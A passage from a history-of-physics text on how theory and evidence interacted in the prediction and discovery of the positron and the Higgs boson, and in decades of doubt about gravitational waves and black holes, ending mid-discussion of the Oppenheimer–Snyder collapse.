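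In classical physics one can discard these solutions, because energy changes continuously and a particle that starts with positive energy therefore never crosses the 1.022 MeV gap between +mc² and −mc². In quantum mechanics electrons jump between states, so an ordinary electron could drop across the gap, emit the difference as radiation and keep falling forever, since there is no lowest state. Dirac pointed out in 1928 that the negative-energy solutions move like particles of the opposite charge. A jump would therefore look like an electron reversing its charge, which nobody had observed. He rejected half the solutions for the time being and called his theory an approximation.

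The Klein–Gordon equation also has negative-energy solutions. Cretu (2019) explains in *Diagnosing Disagreements* that physicists had not studied them carefully because that equation had other faults, such as giving the wrong fine structure for hydrogen. Dirac's equation was too successful for them to neglect its negative-energy solutions. They also could not delete these states, because the equation's correct formula for how electrons scatter light depended on jumps into them.

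The physicist Niels Bohr suggested to Dirac that energy might not be conserved here. Dirac answered that he would rather give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons. Like Einstein, he trusted a conservation law in conditions where nobody had tested it.

### Protons as holes

To explain why ordinary electrons do not fall into negative-energy states, Dirac used the exclusion principle, which Wolfgang Pauli had inferred from the behaviour of atoms. The principle allows only one electron in each state, so electrons cannot fall into negative-energy states that are already occupied. Dirac proposed that almost all of them are. He assumed that this uniform "sea" of electrons is unobservable, but that an empty state in it, or hole, would be noticeable. Removing an electron with charge −e and energy −E changes the total charge by +e and the total energy by +E, so the hole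 behaves like a particle with positive charge and positive energy.

In 1930 Dirac proposed that the holes were protons. The German mathematician Hermann Weyl had already linked the negative-energy solutions to the proton. Physicists then knew of only two basic constituents of matter, the electron and the proton, and the proposal would have reduced them to one. But a proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Dirac hoped that the forces between the electrons in the sea would explain the difference.

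The American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer replied in February 1930 with *On the Theory of Electrons and Protons*. He calculated that a hole would scatter light exactly as strongly as an electron does, whereas a proton should scatter it more weakly by the square of the ratio of the masses, a factor of about 3.4 million. Forces within the sea could not explain the difference, since they would affect both kinds of scattering equally. An electron could also fall into a hole, and both would disappear, emitting radiation. In *Two Notes On the Probability of Radiative Transitions* (1930), Oppenheimer found that if the holes were protons, ordinary matter would last about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, but the Earth has lasted some 10²⁷ times longer.

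Dirac calculated the annihilation rate himself in *On the Annihilation of Electrons and Protons* (1930), where he still treated the holes as protons. He held on to that idea for more than a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dirac, Paul*. Weyl then proved that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, so the holes could not be protons.

Dirac's critics corrected him without a new experiment, using only calculation and familiar facts such as the durability of matter. This gives some support to the view that careful reasoning can achieve a lot with old data. But the episode also resembles Einstein's rejection of the right equations in 1912. Both men misread correct mathematics because they were trying to make it fit something they thought they knew. Dirac thought the list of particles was complete.

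### The prediction of 1931

Oppenheimer had proposed that protons are separate particles and that electrons fill every negative-energy state, leaving no holes. In *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field* (1931), Dirac adopted this picture and considered what a hole would be if one were created. It would be "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. He called it the anti-electron and explained that nobody had seen one because it would soon meet an electron and vanish. Two energetic gamma rays could create an electron and an anti-electron by colliding, but the available gamma-ray sources were far too weak for this to happen noticeably.

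Dirac opened the paper by defending this way of working. He thought the next changes in physics might be too great to find by putting experimental data directly into mathematical form. He proposed that theorists instead extend the mathematics of existing theories and then look for the physical meaning of any new features.

Dirac's prediction persuaded few colleagues. Cretu reports that nobody set out to look for the particle, and quotes the British experimenter Patrick Blackett's later recollection that "nobody took Dirac's theory seriously". *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* recounts Pauli's objection that if anti-electrons existed, anti-protons should too. Dirac had drawn the same conclusion in his paper and did not consider it an objection.

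### Anderson's photographs

Meanwhile, Carl Anderson at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) was photographing cosmic rays, fast particles that reach the Earth from space. He used a cloud chamber in a strong magnetic field. A charged particle leaves a trail of droplets in the chamber, and the field bends the paths of positive and negative particles in opposite directions. A sharper bend means less momentum, and the density of the droplets depends on the particle's charge and speed.

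Some of the tracks appeared to come from positive particles. According to Leone's *An uninvited guest. The positron in early 1930s physics*, Anderson had analysed 3,000 photographs by June 1932 and concluded that these particles could only be protons. This was reasonable for the fastest particles, because very fast protons and electrons leave equally dense trails. But slow protons leave much denser trails than electrons do, and the slower particles' trails were too thin for protons. These particles might have been ordinary electrons travelling upwards, since a negative particle going up bends the same way as a positive one coming down.

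Anderson determined which way the particles were travelling by putting a lead plate across the middle of the chamber. A particle loses energy in the lead, so its track bends more sharply on the side where it comes out. On 2 August 1932 he photographed a particle that had entered from below, passed through six millimetres of lead and curved to the left, as only a positive particle would. If it had the mass of an electron, its energy had fallen from 63 to 23 MeV.

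The track above the plate ruled out a proton. A proton that bent that sharply would have had an energy of only about 0.3 MeV and would have stopped within a tenth of the distance the particle travelled. Anderson also considered whether a gamma ray had knocked two particles out of the lead, one upwards and one downwards. Even then, the upward particle would have been light and positively charged.

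Anderson published a short report in September 1932 and a full paper in March 1933, by which time he had found 15 such tracks in 1,300 photographs. He could conclude only that the particle's charge was less than twice the proton's and its mass less than twenty times the electron's. These limits established that there was a new light particle, but they were a weak test of Dirac's claim that its mass equals the electron's.

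Dirac's prediction does not seem to have guided Anderson. *Relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum field theory* (2025) describes him as apparently unaware of the theory, and *The Positive Electron*, a catalogue note from the American Institute of Physics, calls the discovery serendipitous and "not led by theory". Oppenheimer had written his letter about the holes from Caltech two years earlier, so the idea was at least known at Anderson's institute. Anderson found the particle fourteen months after Dirac submitted his paper, using one cloud chamber and naturally occurring particles, during research he was doing anyway.

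### Blackett, Occhialini and the missing gamma rays

Early in 1933 Blackett and the Italian physicist Giuseppe Occhialini, working in Cambridge, photographed cosmic rays producing electrons and positrons together. They tentatively connected the positrons with Dirac's holes. On this reading, a gamma ray had lifted an electron out of the sea, producing an ordinary electron and leaving a hole. The gamma ray needs at least 1.022 MeV, the energy of the gap, to do this.

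The same process explained a three-year-old anomaly. In 1930 Chung-Yao Chao, also at Caltech, had found that lead absorbs energetic gamma rays more strongly than theory predicted, and physicists in Germany and Britain reported similar effects. A gamma ray that passes close to a nucleus can turn into an electron and a positron, which removes it from the beam. The chance of this grows with the square of the nucleus's charge, so it is about 40 times greater for a lead atom than for an aluminium atom. The positron soon meets an electron, and the two usually turn into two gamma rays of 0.511 MeV each.

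Dunker (2018), in *Who discovered positron annihilation?*, credits Theodor Heiting, a doctoral student in Halle, with identifying these gamma rays. In 1933 Heiting directed gamma rays of 2.6 MeV at aluminium, iron, copper and lead. All four gave off secondary radiation of 0.52 ± 0.02 MeV, which he attributed to positrons annihilating with electrons. This result tested Dirac's theory much more closely than Anderson's limit on the positron's mass did.

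Dirac wrote that the available gamma rays could not produce positrons. He had considered two gamma rays colliding, but a single one passing a nucleus is enough, so physicists had probably been making positrons with ordinary radioactive sources before he wrote this. The French physicists Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot had photographed tracks that curved the wrong way for electrons, and had dismissed them as experimental faults. Dirac did not use any evidence for the particle, but some existed that nobody had understood.

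Even the photographs did not convince everyone. Bohr at first regarded Blackett's as "pathological", and in May 1933 Pauli told Dirac that he would not believe in the holes even if someone proved that the anti-electron existed. Cretu argues that both men resisted because they judged the theory by whether it helped with unsolved problems about the atomic nucleus, not out of mere stubbornness. Physicists generally accepted the positron by the Solvay Conference of 1933, after experimenters had learned to produce it with radioactive sources instead of waiting for cosmic rays.

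### Was the positron already in the equation?

Dirac's mathematics contained the positron before he accepted it, but he reached both the equation and the particle by arguments that were partly wrong. Negative-energy solutions alone do not imply a new particle. Dirac also needed the exclusion principle and an unobservable sea of electrons, an idea physicists have since dropped. *Relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum field theory* explains that the modern theory puts electrons and positrons on an equal footing, so treating one as a gap in a sea of the other is artificial. Dirac's reason for insisting on a first-order equation was not a general law either, since physicists have revived the second-order Klein–Gordon equation for particles without spin.

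His prediction was also unusually easy to confirm, because making a positron takes little energy. The anti-proton, which he predicted in the same paper, requires 1,836 times as much, and physicists did not produce one until 1955, with a large accelerator at Berkeley. The paper's main subject was a third possibility, an isolated magnetic pole, which would explain why electric charge comes in whole multiples of a basic unit. Dirac thought this idea was comparable in many ways to his idea about negative energies. Arthur Eddington refereed the paper and recommended publication, but doubted that the new part would lead anywhere, according to the Royal Society's summary of *Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (1931). Physicists have looked for isolated magnetic poles ever since and have not found one.

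## What was already known when the Higgs boson was predicted?

Physicists took 48 years to find the Higgs boson, whereas Carl Anderson photographed a positron fourteen months after Dirac predicted it. Peter Higgs mentioned the particle in a 1964 paper about a mathematical difficulty rather than any particular force. Steven Weinberg built it into a theory of the weak force in 1967, and over the next four decades experiments confirmed almost everything else in that theory. By 2012 physicists had strong reasons to expect either a Higgs boson or some substitute for it, but they could not calculate its mass, so they did not know how powerful a collider they needed.

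### A short-range force with massless carriers

The weak force causes beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described this as an event at a single point. One measured number, the Fermi constant G_F = 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², sets the strength of the force. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts. Physicists also use this unit for mass, and a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV.) Fermi's theory worked well at low energies, but the probabilities calculated from it grow with energy. Quigg (2015), in *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective*, explains that the probabilities for one type of collision between a neutrino and an electron become impossible above 617 GeV, so something new had to appear below that energy.

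The obvious fix was to add a particle that carries the weak force, as the photon carries electromagnetism. A heavier carrier gives a force a shorter range. The weak force reaches only about 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton, which suggested a carrier with a mass of very roughly 100 GeV. But simply adding heavy carriers removed the impossible probabilities from some processes and produced them in others, such as an electron and a positron turning into two carriers.

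Electromagnetism avoids such trouble because it has a gauge symmetry, which is a symmetry that can act differently at each point in space and time. It changes the photon's field A to A − ∂α, where α is any function of position and time and ∂α is its rate of change. If the photon had mass m, the theory would contain a term proportional to m²A². Changing A would change that term, so the symmetry holds only if m is zero.

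Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills extended gauge symmetry to other forces in 1954 and ran into the same restriction. In 1961 Sheldon Glashow found the symmetry that physicists still use to describe the weak and electromagnetic forces together. He relied on clues from experiments, including the discovery in the 1950s that beta decay distinguishes left from right. Quigg notes that other theorists read the clues differently and that nobody can yet deduce the correct symmetry from a higher principle. Glashow's version had four massless force carriers, but only one of them, the photon, is massless in nature. It also required the electron to be massless.

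### The Higgs mechanism

Physicists found a possible solution in superconductors. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld discovered that a superconductor expels magnetic fields, which penetrate only a thin layer at its surface. Inside the material, electromagnetism has a short range, as if the photon had mass. The equations keep their gauge symmetry, but the paired electrons that fill the material hide it. Yoichiro Nambu applied the idea of hidden symmetry to particle physics in 1960, and Philip Anderson, a solid-state physicist, suggested in 1963 that hidden symmetry could give mass to force carriers in empty space.

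The mechanism starts with a field φ whose energy, at each point of space, is

V(φ) = −½μ²φ² + ¼λφ⁴,

where μ and λ are positive numbers. The energy is lowest when φ has the size v = μ/√λ, so even empty space contains a non-zero field. If φ has two components, the lowest-energy values form a circle of radius v, like the bottom of the groove around the raised centre of a wine bottle's base. The equations treat every point on the circle alike, but the field has to settle at one of them.

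Moving the field along the circle takes no energy, and in quantum theory this implies a massless particle. Jeffrey Goldstone had pointed this out, but nobody had observed such a particle, which looked like a serious objection. Moving the field inward or outward from the circle takes energy, which implies a particle with mass √(2λ)v, the Higgs boson.

With a gauge symmetry, the field also interacts with the force carrier through a term proportional to g²φ²A², where g is the strength of the force. Once φ settles at v, this term becomes g²v²A², which has the same form as a mass term. The carrier therefore acquires a mass proportional to gv without anyone adding a forbidden term to the equations. A massless carrier can vibrate in two ways and a massive one in three. Goldstone's massless particle becomes the third vibration, so neither of the two unwanted massless particles remains.

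In early 1964 Walter Gilbert argued that special relativity rules out spontaneous symmetry breaking without massless particles. Higgs found a loophole in Gilbert's argument and then worked out an example. He didn't know that Robert Brout and François Englert had published their own version a few weeks earlier. Gerald Guralnik, Richard Hagen and Tom Kibble followed later that year. Ellis (2026) notes in *The search for the Higgs Boson and the EBH mechanism* that only Higgs's second paper explicitly mentions the massive particle now called the Higgs boson. None of the six physicists who published versions of the mechanism was trying to explain the weak force.

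In 1967 Weinberg combined the Higgs mechanism with Glashow's symmetry, as Abdus Salam did independently. Glashow's four massless carriers can each vibrate in two ways, and Weinberg's field has four components, for a total of twelve. Once three of the carriers (W⁺, W⁻ and Z) gain mass, they account for nine of the twelve and the photon for two, and the last is the Higgs boson. The known strength of the weak force also fixes the field's value in empty space, v = (√2 G_F)^(−½) = 246 GeV. The same field can give electrons and quarks their masses, but each of those masses is a free parameter.

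### The evidence before 2012

Few physicists paid attention to Weinberg's paper at first, because nobody knew whether the theory gave finite answers beyond a first approximation. Gerard 't Hooft, working with Martinus Veltman, proved in 1971 that it does, once experimenters have measured a limited number of free parameters. The proof persuaded many theorists before there was any new data.

The first major experimental test of Weinberg's theory came in 1973. The theory contains an electrically neutral force carrier, the Z, so neutrinos should sometimes bounce off other particles without turning into electrons or muons (heavier relatives of the electron). The Gargamelle experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found these events, which physicists call neutral currents.

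The strength of neutral currents depends on a free parameter called the mixing angle, θ, and measuring it made it possible to predict the carriers' masses. To a first approximation,

M_W = (πα/√2 G_F)^½ / sin θ = 37.3 GeV / sin θ, and M_Z = M_W / cos θ,

where α ≈ 1/137 is the strength of electromagnetism. With sin²θ ≈ 0.23 the masses come to 78 and 89 GeV, and quantum corrections raise both by about 3%. In 1983 experimenters at CERN found both particles, whose masses are 80 and 91 GeV. So theorists predicted the W and Z quite accurately, but only with the help of three measured numbers.

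LEP, an electron–positron collider that CERN ran from 1989 to 2000, then provided indirect information about the Higgs boson's mass. A particle too heavy for a collider to produce still slightly changes the results of other processes. For the top quark, the heaviest known particle, this effect grows with the square of its mass, and physicists used it to predict that mass to within about 10% before experimenters found the particle in 1995. The Higgs boson's effect grows only with the logarithm of its mass, so doubling the mass of a heavy Higgs boson shifts one of the main relations between the measured quantities by about a third of one per cent. Even so, such data gave a mass estimate of 100 ± 30 GeV in 2011, according to *Topics in Higgs Physics* (2017). The estimate depended on Weinberg's simple version of the theory being correct, so it could not by itself show that the particle existed.

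### Why something had to appear near 1 TeV

In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Hank Thacker found a reason to expect a discovery even if there was no Higgs boson. They considered collisions between W particles vibrating in the third way, the one that comes from the field. Quantum mechanics assigns each type of collision an amplitude, from which physicists calculate its probability, and the size of this amplitude cannot exceed 1. Without a Higgs boson, the amplitude given in *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking and the Higgs Sector* is approximately

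a = G_F s / (8π√2),

where s is the square of the collision energy. It reaches 1 at an energy of (8π√2/G_F)^½, or about 1.75 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV). Above that, the calculated probabilities make no sense.

A Higgs boson passing between the colliding particles contributes an amplitude of the opposite sign, which cancels the growth. At high energies the amplitude for two W particles then levels off at a size of G_F m_H²/(4π√2), where m_H is the mass of the Higgs boson. A heavy enough Higgs boson would still make this too large. Pairs of W, Z and Higgs particles can also turn into one another, and for the worst mixture of these pairs the amplitude is 3/2 times as large. Requiring

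3G_F m_H² / (8π√2) ≤ 1

gives m_H ≤ (8π√2/3G_F)^½, which is 1.01 TeV.

The exact figure depends on how strictly one applies the condition; *The Standard Model*, a set of lectures, arrives at 850 GeV. The Higgs boson could have been heavier than this limit, but then the usual method of approximation would have failed and W, Z and Higgs particles would have interacted strongly at energies around 1 TeV, as *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions* explains. Experimenters could look for those strong interactions too, so *Collider Physics within the Standard Model* (2013) calls the argument a theorem that guarantees a Higgs boson, other new physics or both at energies of a few TeV.

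This is an unusually strong result to get from theory, because it needs only the measured strength of the weak force, the existence of the W and Z, and the rule that probabilities cannot exceed one. Similar reasoning had already shown that Fermi's theory must fail below 617 GeV, and the discovery of the W at 80 GeV confirmed this. However, the argument did not determine which of the possibilities was true. Some theorists, including Weinberg, explored theories in which the Higgs boson is made of smaller particles, as the pairs in a superconductor are made of electrons.

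### The missing mass

The mass of the Higgs boson is √(2λ)v, and the theory does not fix λ. In 1975 experiments had ruled out little more than masses below about 15 MeV, so even with the later upper limit of 1 TeV, the possible masses spanned a factor of more than 60,000. That year John Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos made the first systematic study of how the particle might show up in experiments. They could estimate how it would decay for any given mass, but they apologised to experimenters for having no idea what the mass was. Their paper, published in 1976, ends with the caution that "we do not want to encourage big experimental searches for the Higgs boson". Ellis now describes this as somewhat tongue-in-cheek, but it was reasonable advice when nobody knew which masses to search.

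| Date | Evidence | Mass of the Higgs boson (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Neutrons scattering off nuclei | above 0.015 |
| 1977 | Lee, Quigg and Thacker's argument | below about 1,000 |
| 2000 | Searches at LEP | above 114.4 |
| 2011 | Precision measurements | 100 ± 30 |
| Early 2012 | All direct searches | parts of the range 116–127, or above 600 |
| July 2012 | Discovery | 126.0 ± 0.6 and 125.3 ± 0.6 |

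Experimenters did most of this narrowing. In 2000, LEP's last year, one of its four experiments recorded a few events that suggested a mass of about 115 GeV, but the other three did not confirm the signal. The experiments looked for Higgs bosons produced together with a Z boson. We now know this takes at least 216 GeV (125 for the Higgs and 91 for the Z), and LEP's highest energy was 206 GeV.

### The discovery and what remains unmeasured

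CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collides protons at much higher energies. Two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, looked for Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of photons or pairs of Z particles, among other things. They could calculate the mass of whatever had produced the decay products from the products' total energy and momentum. Higgs bosons would appear as an excess of events at one mass.

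Both teams announced such an excess on 4 July 2012. The ATLAS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a New Particle*, reported a mass of 126.0 GeV and a significance of 5.9 standard deviations. Known processes alone would produce an excess that large about 1.7 times in a billion. The team had fixed its main selection rules before looking at the 2012 data. The CMS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, found 125.3 GeV and 5.0 standard deviations. These results established that there was a new particle, and further measurements showed that it behaves like the Higgs boson of Weinberg's theory.

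So far, measurements of the Higgs boson agree with the theory. The ATLAS team's *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026) reports 0.990 times as many Higgs events as the theory predicts, with an uncertainty of about 5%. The ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS completes its Run 2 portrait of the Higgs boson* reports that the strength of the particle's interactions with the W and Z bosons, the two heaviest quarks and the tau (the heaviest relative of the electron) agrees with the theory to within 4–10%. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* gives the mass as 125.065 ± 0.088 GeV.

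The evidence is weaker for lighter particles. SciTechDaily's *A Glimpse of New Physics?* reports that ATLAS has seen signs of the Higgs boson decaying into muons at 3.4 standard deviations, short of the five that particle physicists usually require for a discovery. Nobody has yet measured its interaction with electrons, so the idea that the Higgs field gives the electron its mass is still an assumption.

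Physicists also know little about how the Higgs boson interacts with itself. If the formula for V(φ) is right, the measured mass implies that λ is about 0.13, which fixes the strength of this interaction. The direct test is to look for the extremely rare collisions that produce two Higgs bosons at once. *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (2026) reports only a 1.1-standard-deviation hint of such pairs, and limits the self-interaction only to between −0.71 and 6.1 times the predicted strength. The formula for V(φ) is therefore still largely untested away from its minimum. The LHC shut down in June 2026 for an upgrade that should let it produce many more of these pairs, and RMF24's *CERN wyłącza Wielki Zderzacz Hadronów. Nadchodzi HiLumi LHC* gives 2030 as the planned restart date.

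## Why did theorists doubt gravitational waves and black holes for decades?

Theorists who accepted Einstein's equations of general relativity disagreed for decades about what the equations predict, even though the theory has no missing number like the mass of the Higgs boson. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, decided in 1936 that they do not exist, and changed his mind again within months. Other theorists accepted the waves but doubted that orbiting stars produce them. Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that describes a black hole within weeks of Einstein completing the equations, but many physicists doubted for the next half-century that such objects exist. The equations were right, but theorists made mistakes in reasoning from them, and it took both better calculations and new observations to correct those mistakes.

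### Why moving masses send out waves

In general relativity, when a mass moves, the change in its pull spreads at the speed of light, so masses that move back and forth can send out ripples. Einstein worked by analogy with electromagnetism, in which accelerating charges emit light and radio waves. He assumed the gravitational field was weak, which makes his equations look much like those of electromagnetism.

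The analogy is imperfect. When one mass accelerates, something else recoils with equal and opposite momentum, so the strongest kind of wave cancels out. A star that swells and shrinks evenly also produces no waves, because its total mass stays the same. Only motion that changes the shape of the arrangement of mass produces waves, as when two stars circle each other.

Einstein's 1916 paper implied that a star pulsating evenly in all directions would radiate gravitational waves. In *On Gravitational Waves* (1918), he withdrew this result because of "a regrettable error in calculation". Gunnar Nordström, whose own theory of gravity had been the main rival to Einstein's, had probably alerted him to the error, according to notes in the Einstein Papers. The new paper contained the quadrupole formula, which gives the energy the waves carry away. Arthur Eddington found in 1922 that the formula's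 result was too small by a factor of two.

For masses m₁ and m₂ circling each other at a distance a, the corrected formula gives a power of

(32G⁴/5c⁵) × m₁²m₂²(m₁ + m₂)/a⁵.

The power that orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves is tiny because its formula divides by the fifth power of the speed of light. The Earth and the Sun together radiate about 200 watts this way, roughly what a desktop computer uses. A passing wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in the direction at right angles, then does the reverse. The first wave that physicists detected, in 2015, stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 10²¹, enough to change the distance between the Earth and the Sun by about the width of an atom.

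### Einstein's paper against the waves

By 1936 Einstein was at Princeton, where he and his assistant Nathan Rosen looked for a wave that satisfied the full equations and not just the weak-field approximation. Each time they tried to describe a wave with flat fronts, they found a singularity, a place where numbers in the metric become infinite or otherwise stop making sense. They concluded that the full equations do not allow gravitational waves.

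*Einstein Versus the Physical Review* (Kennefick, 2005) recounts how the journal received the paper on 1 June and returned it in July with ten pages of criticism from an anonymous referee. Einstein replied that he had not authorised the editor to show it to specialists, dismissed the comments as erroneous and withdrew the paper. Another journal accepted it unchanged. The *Physical Review*'s logbook later confirmed that the referee was the cosmologist Howard Percy Robertson. That autumn Robertson befriended Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, and the two found an error in Infeld's version of the proof. Einstein told Infeld that he had found a mistake in his own version the night before. In a lecture already scheduled for the next day, Einstein explained why the proof failed and said he did not know whether gravitational waves existed.

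Robertson had also suggested a remedy in the report that Einstein had dismissed. The same mathematics describes waves that spread out from a line, like ripples around a long rod. In that case, the singularity lies on the line, where one would expect the source to be. The paper appeared in early 1937 with the opposite conclusion.

A singularity can result from the choice of coordinates. For example, the North Pole has no definite longitude, but the ground there is ordinary. Physicists in the 1930s had no general method for telling such singularities from real ones, and historians long assumed that this misled Einstein. Blum (2022), in *Einstein's second-biggest blunder*, uses the referee's report to argue that Einstein probably made a simpler mistake. He and Rosen seem to have used a quantity calculated from the metric as a coordinate. In flat, empty space, which is a wave of zero strength,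 this quantity has the same value everywhere, so it cannot distinguish one place from another.

Robertson corrected Einstein, the leading expert on general relativity, without any new measurement, much as Oppenheimer and Weyl had corrected Dirac. Rosen still denied that gravitational waves with flat fronts were possible, and Hermann Bondi, Felix Pirani and Ivor Robinson did not publish the refutation until 1959.

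### Do orbiting stars lose energy?

Even if the equations allowed gravitational waves, the waves might have no physical effect. In 1955 Rosen calculated that the waves in his paper with Einstein carried no energy. The equivalence principle made this hard to dispute. A freely falling observer feels no gravity, so one can always choose a viewpoint from which the field's energy at a given point is zero. Orbiting stars are also in free fall, and theorists disagreed about whether they accelerate in the sense needed to produce waves.

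Nobody could solve the equations exactly for two orbiting bodies, so theorists used approximations. The effect of gravitational waves on the orbit appears only after several rounds of correction, each with many terms to collect. Kennefick's *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* describes the results.

| Year | Theorists | Calculated effect on two orbiting stars |
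|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Landau and Lifshitz | lose energy, as the quadrupole formula predicts |
| 1947 | Hu | gain energy (he had first found a loss) |
| 1951 | Infeld and Scheidegger | no effect |
| 1958 | Trautman | lose energy, but at a different rate |
| 1960 | Peres | lose energy, as the formula predicts (he had first found a gain) |
| 1965 | Smith and Havas | gain energy |
| 1970 | Chandrasekhar and Esposito; Burke and Thorne | lose energy, as the formula predicts |

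In January 1957 specialists in relativity and other theoretical physicists met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to discuss the role of gravity in physics. Bondi, who chaired the session on gravitational waves, was unsure about them. *Gravitation and General Relativity at King's College London* (2018) recounts that he mimed waving dumbbells and asked whether this transmitted energy. Pirani showed that a passing wave moves neighbouring free particles relative to each other, whatever coordinates one uses.

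Richard Feynman, who had missed that session, turned this into an argument about friction. *An Expanded Version of the Remarks by R.P. Feynman on the Reality* (Rickles and DeWitt, 2011) reproduces it. In his example, a particle touches a stick and can slide along it. The wave moves the particle back and forth by an amount proportional to its distance from the stick's centre. The forces between the stick's atoms keep its length almost constant, so the particle rubs against it. The rubbing produces heat, and the energy for this heat can only come from the wave.

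Feynman then argued that such a device could also produce waves. If it takes energy from a wave, the wave must be weaker behind it, since otherwise a row of such devices could extract unlimited energy. The device weakens the wave by sending out another that partly cancels it. So the device should also emit waves when a motor drives it.

This is a good example of insight saving a lot of work, and Bondi published a similar argument the same year. But the argument did not settle whether stars in free fall lose energy at the rate the formula gives, and theorists were still getting conflicting answers in the 1960s. Kennefick writes that they had trouble escaping a circle, because they judged a method by whether it gave the right answer but could learn the right answer only from a method they trusted.

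### Weber's detections

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who was also at Chapel Hill, looked for the waves using suspended aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne. A wave of about 1,660 cycles per second would make them ring. To exclude local disturbances, he looked for signals that appeared in separate detectors at the same time. In 1969 he announced that he had found some. By 1973 he was claiming about seven a day more than chance would produce, mostly from the direction of the Milky Way's centre, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010).

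About ten groups tried to repeat his results, and none succeeded. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) reports that a similar detector built by Richard Garwin of IBM recorded a single pulse in six months, which was probably noise.

The signals were also implausibly strong. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* puts the sensitivity of Weber's design at about one part in 10¹⁶ for pulses lasting a millisecond. To produce a pulse detectable at that sensitivity, a source at the centre of the Milky Way would have to turn roughly twenty times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves. Seven such pulses a day would use up all the stars in the galaxy within a few million years, but the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

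This calculation uses the energy of the waves, whose existence theorists had doubted only a few years earlier. Theory therefore helped physicists judge a doubtful observation, although it took the failed replications to discredit Weber's claims. Kennefick credits the claims with attracting many more experimenters to the subject and prompting theorists to think about what could produce strong waves.

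### The Hulse–Taylor pulsar

Better evidence came in 1974, when Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar that circles another star every 7.75 hours. They used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which had not been built to find such an object. A pulsar is a neutron star, the extremely dense remains of a larger star, that sends out radio pulses as it spins. This one pulses 17 times a second, and astronomers can follow its orbit by timing the pulses. The orbit is strongly elongated, and its point of closest approach shifts by 4.2 degrees a year, about 35,000 times as fast as the shift that relativity causes in Mercury's orbit.

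*Gravitational Radiation* explains why the system is such a good test: astronomers can measure everything the prediction needs before they consider the loss of energy. The speed at which the orbit turns gives the total mass of the two stars. The slowing of the pulsar's clock as it approaches its companion gives a different combination of the masses. Together these measurements give 1.438 and 1.390 times the mass of the Sun. The quadrupole formula then predicts how fast the orbital period P changes,

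dP/dt = −(192π/5) × (2πT/P)^(5/3) × f × m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/3),

where the masses are in units of the Sun's mass and T = GM/c³ for the Sun, or 4.925 millionths of a second. The factor f depends on how elongated the orbit is. Here it is about 12, because the stars radiate most strongly when they are close together. The result is −2.403 × 10⁻¹², which means that the period should shrink by 76 millionths of a second each year. The effect on the timing accumulates, so after 31 years the stars reach their closest approach about 40 seconds earlier than they would with a constant period.

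Weisberg and Huang (2016), in *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, analysed 9,257 pulse arrival times from 1981 to 2012. After correcting by about 1% for the different accelerations of the pulsar and the solar system within the galaxy, they found that the orbit shrinks at 0.9983 ± 0.0016 times the predicted rate. An earlier analysis had given 0.997 ± 0.002, and the agreement improved mainly because astronomers had better measurements of the galaxy. The agreement to within a fraction of a per cent is therefore less certain than the overall match.

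When Taylor and his colleagues announced agreement to within about 20% in 1980, some theorists objected that it could not yet count as a test of general relativity because nobody had properly derived the quadrupole formula from the theory for stars held together by their own gravity. Eddington had raised the same doubt in 1922. The announcement prompted new calculations, most of which supported the formula, and the dispute slowly died away. Kennefick thinks the pulsar data helped end it by discrediting methods that gave a different answer, which helped theorists agree on what general relativity predicted.

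### From Schwarzschild's solution to Penrose's theorem

Schwarzschild's solution describes space-time around a spherical mass M. It contains the factor 1 − r_s/r, where r is the distance from the centre and r_s = 2GM/c². At r = r_s, now called the Schwarzschild radius, this factor is zero and one term in the metric becomes infinite. For the Sun, r_s is 2.95 kilometres. The solution applies only to the empty space outside a body, and every known body was far larger than its Schwarzschild radius, so researchers noted the problem but did not pursue it, as *2020 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2020) recounts.

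In 1933 the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître recognised that the infinity at this radius is only a fault of the coordinates, like the undefined longitude at the North Pole. Six years later Einstein still argued in print that no real object could shrink to that size. He calculated that particles circling in a cluster under their own gravity would have to reach the speed of light before the cluster became as small as its Schwarzschild radius. The calculation was sound, but it applied only to clusters in balance. Einstein concluded from the lack of a stable state that nothing could become so small, but it could equally mean that the cluster would collapse.

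Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder calculated such a collapse in the same year. They considered a ball of matter with no internal pressure and found that it falls through its Schwarzschild radius in a finite time, as measured by a clock falling with it. From far away, the fall seems to slow down and the light grows dimmer and redder. They wrote that the star tends to "close itself off from any communication with a distant observer". A leading textbook of 1942 devoted a page to Einstein's argument and did not mention their calculation, according to *Astrophysical evidence for the existence of black holes*.

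Oppenheimer and Snyder's result was open to a reasonable objection because it assumed a perfectly round ball of matter, all of which reached the centre at once. In an irregular, rotating star, the pieces might miss each other and fly out again.

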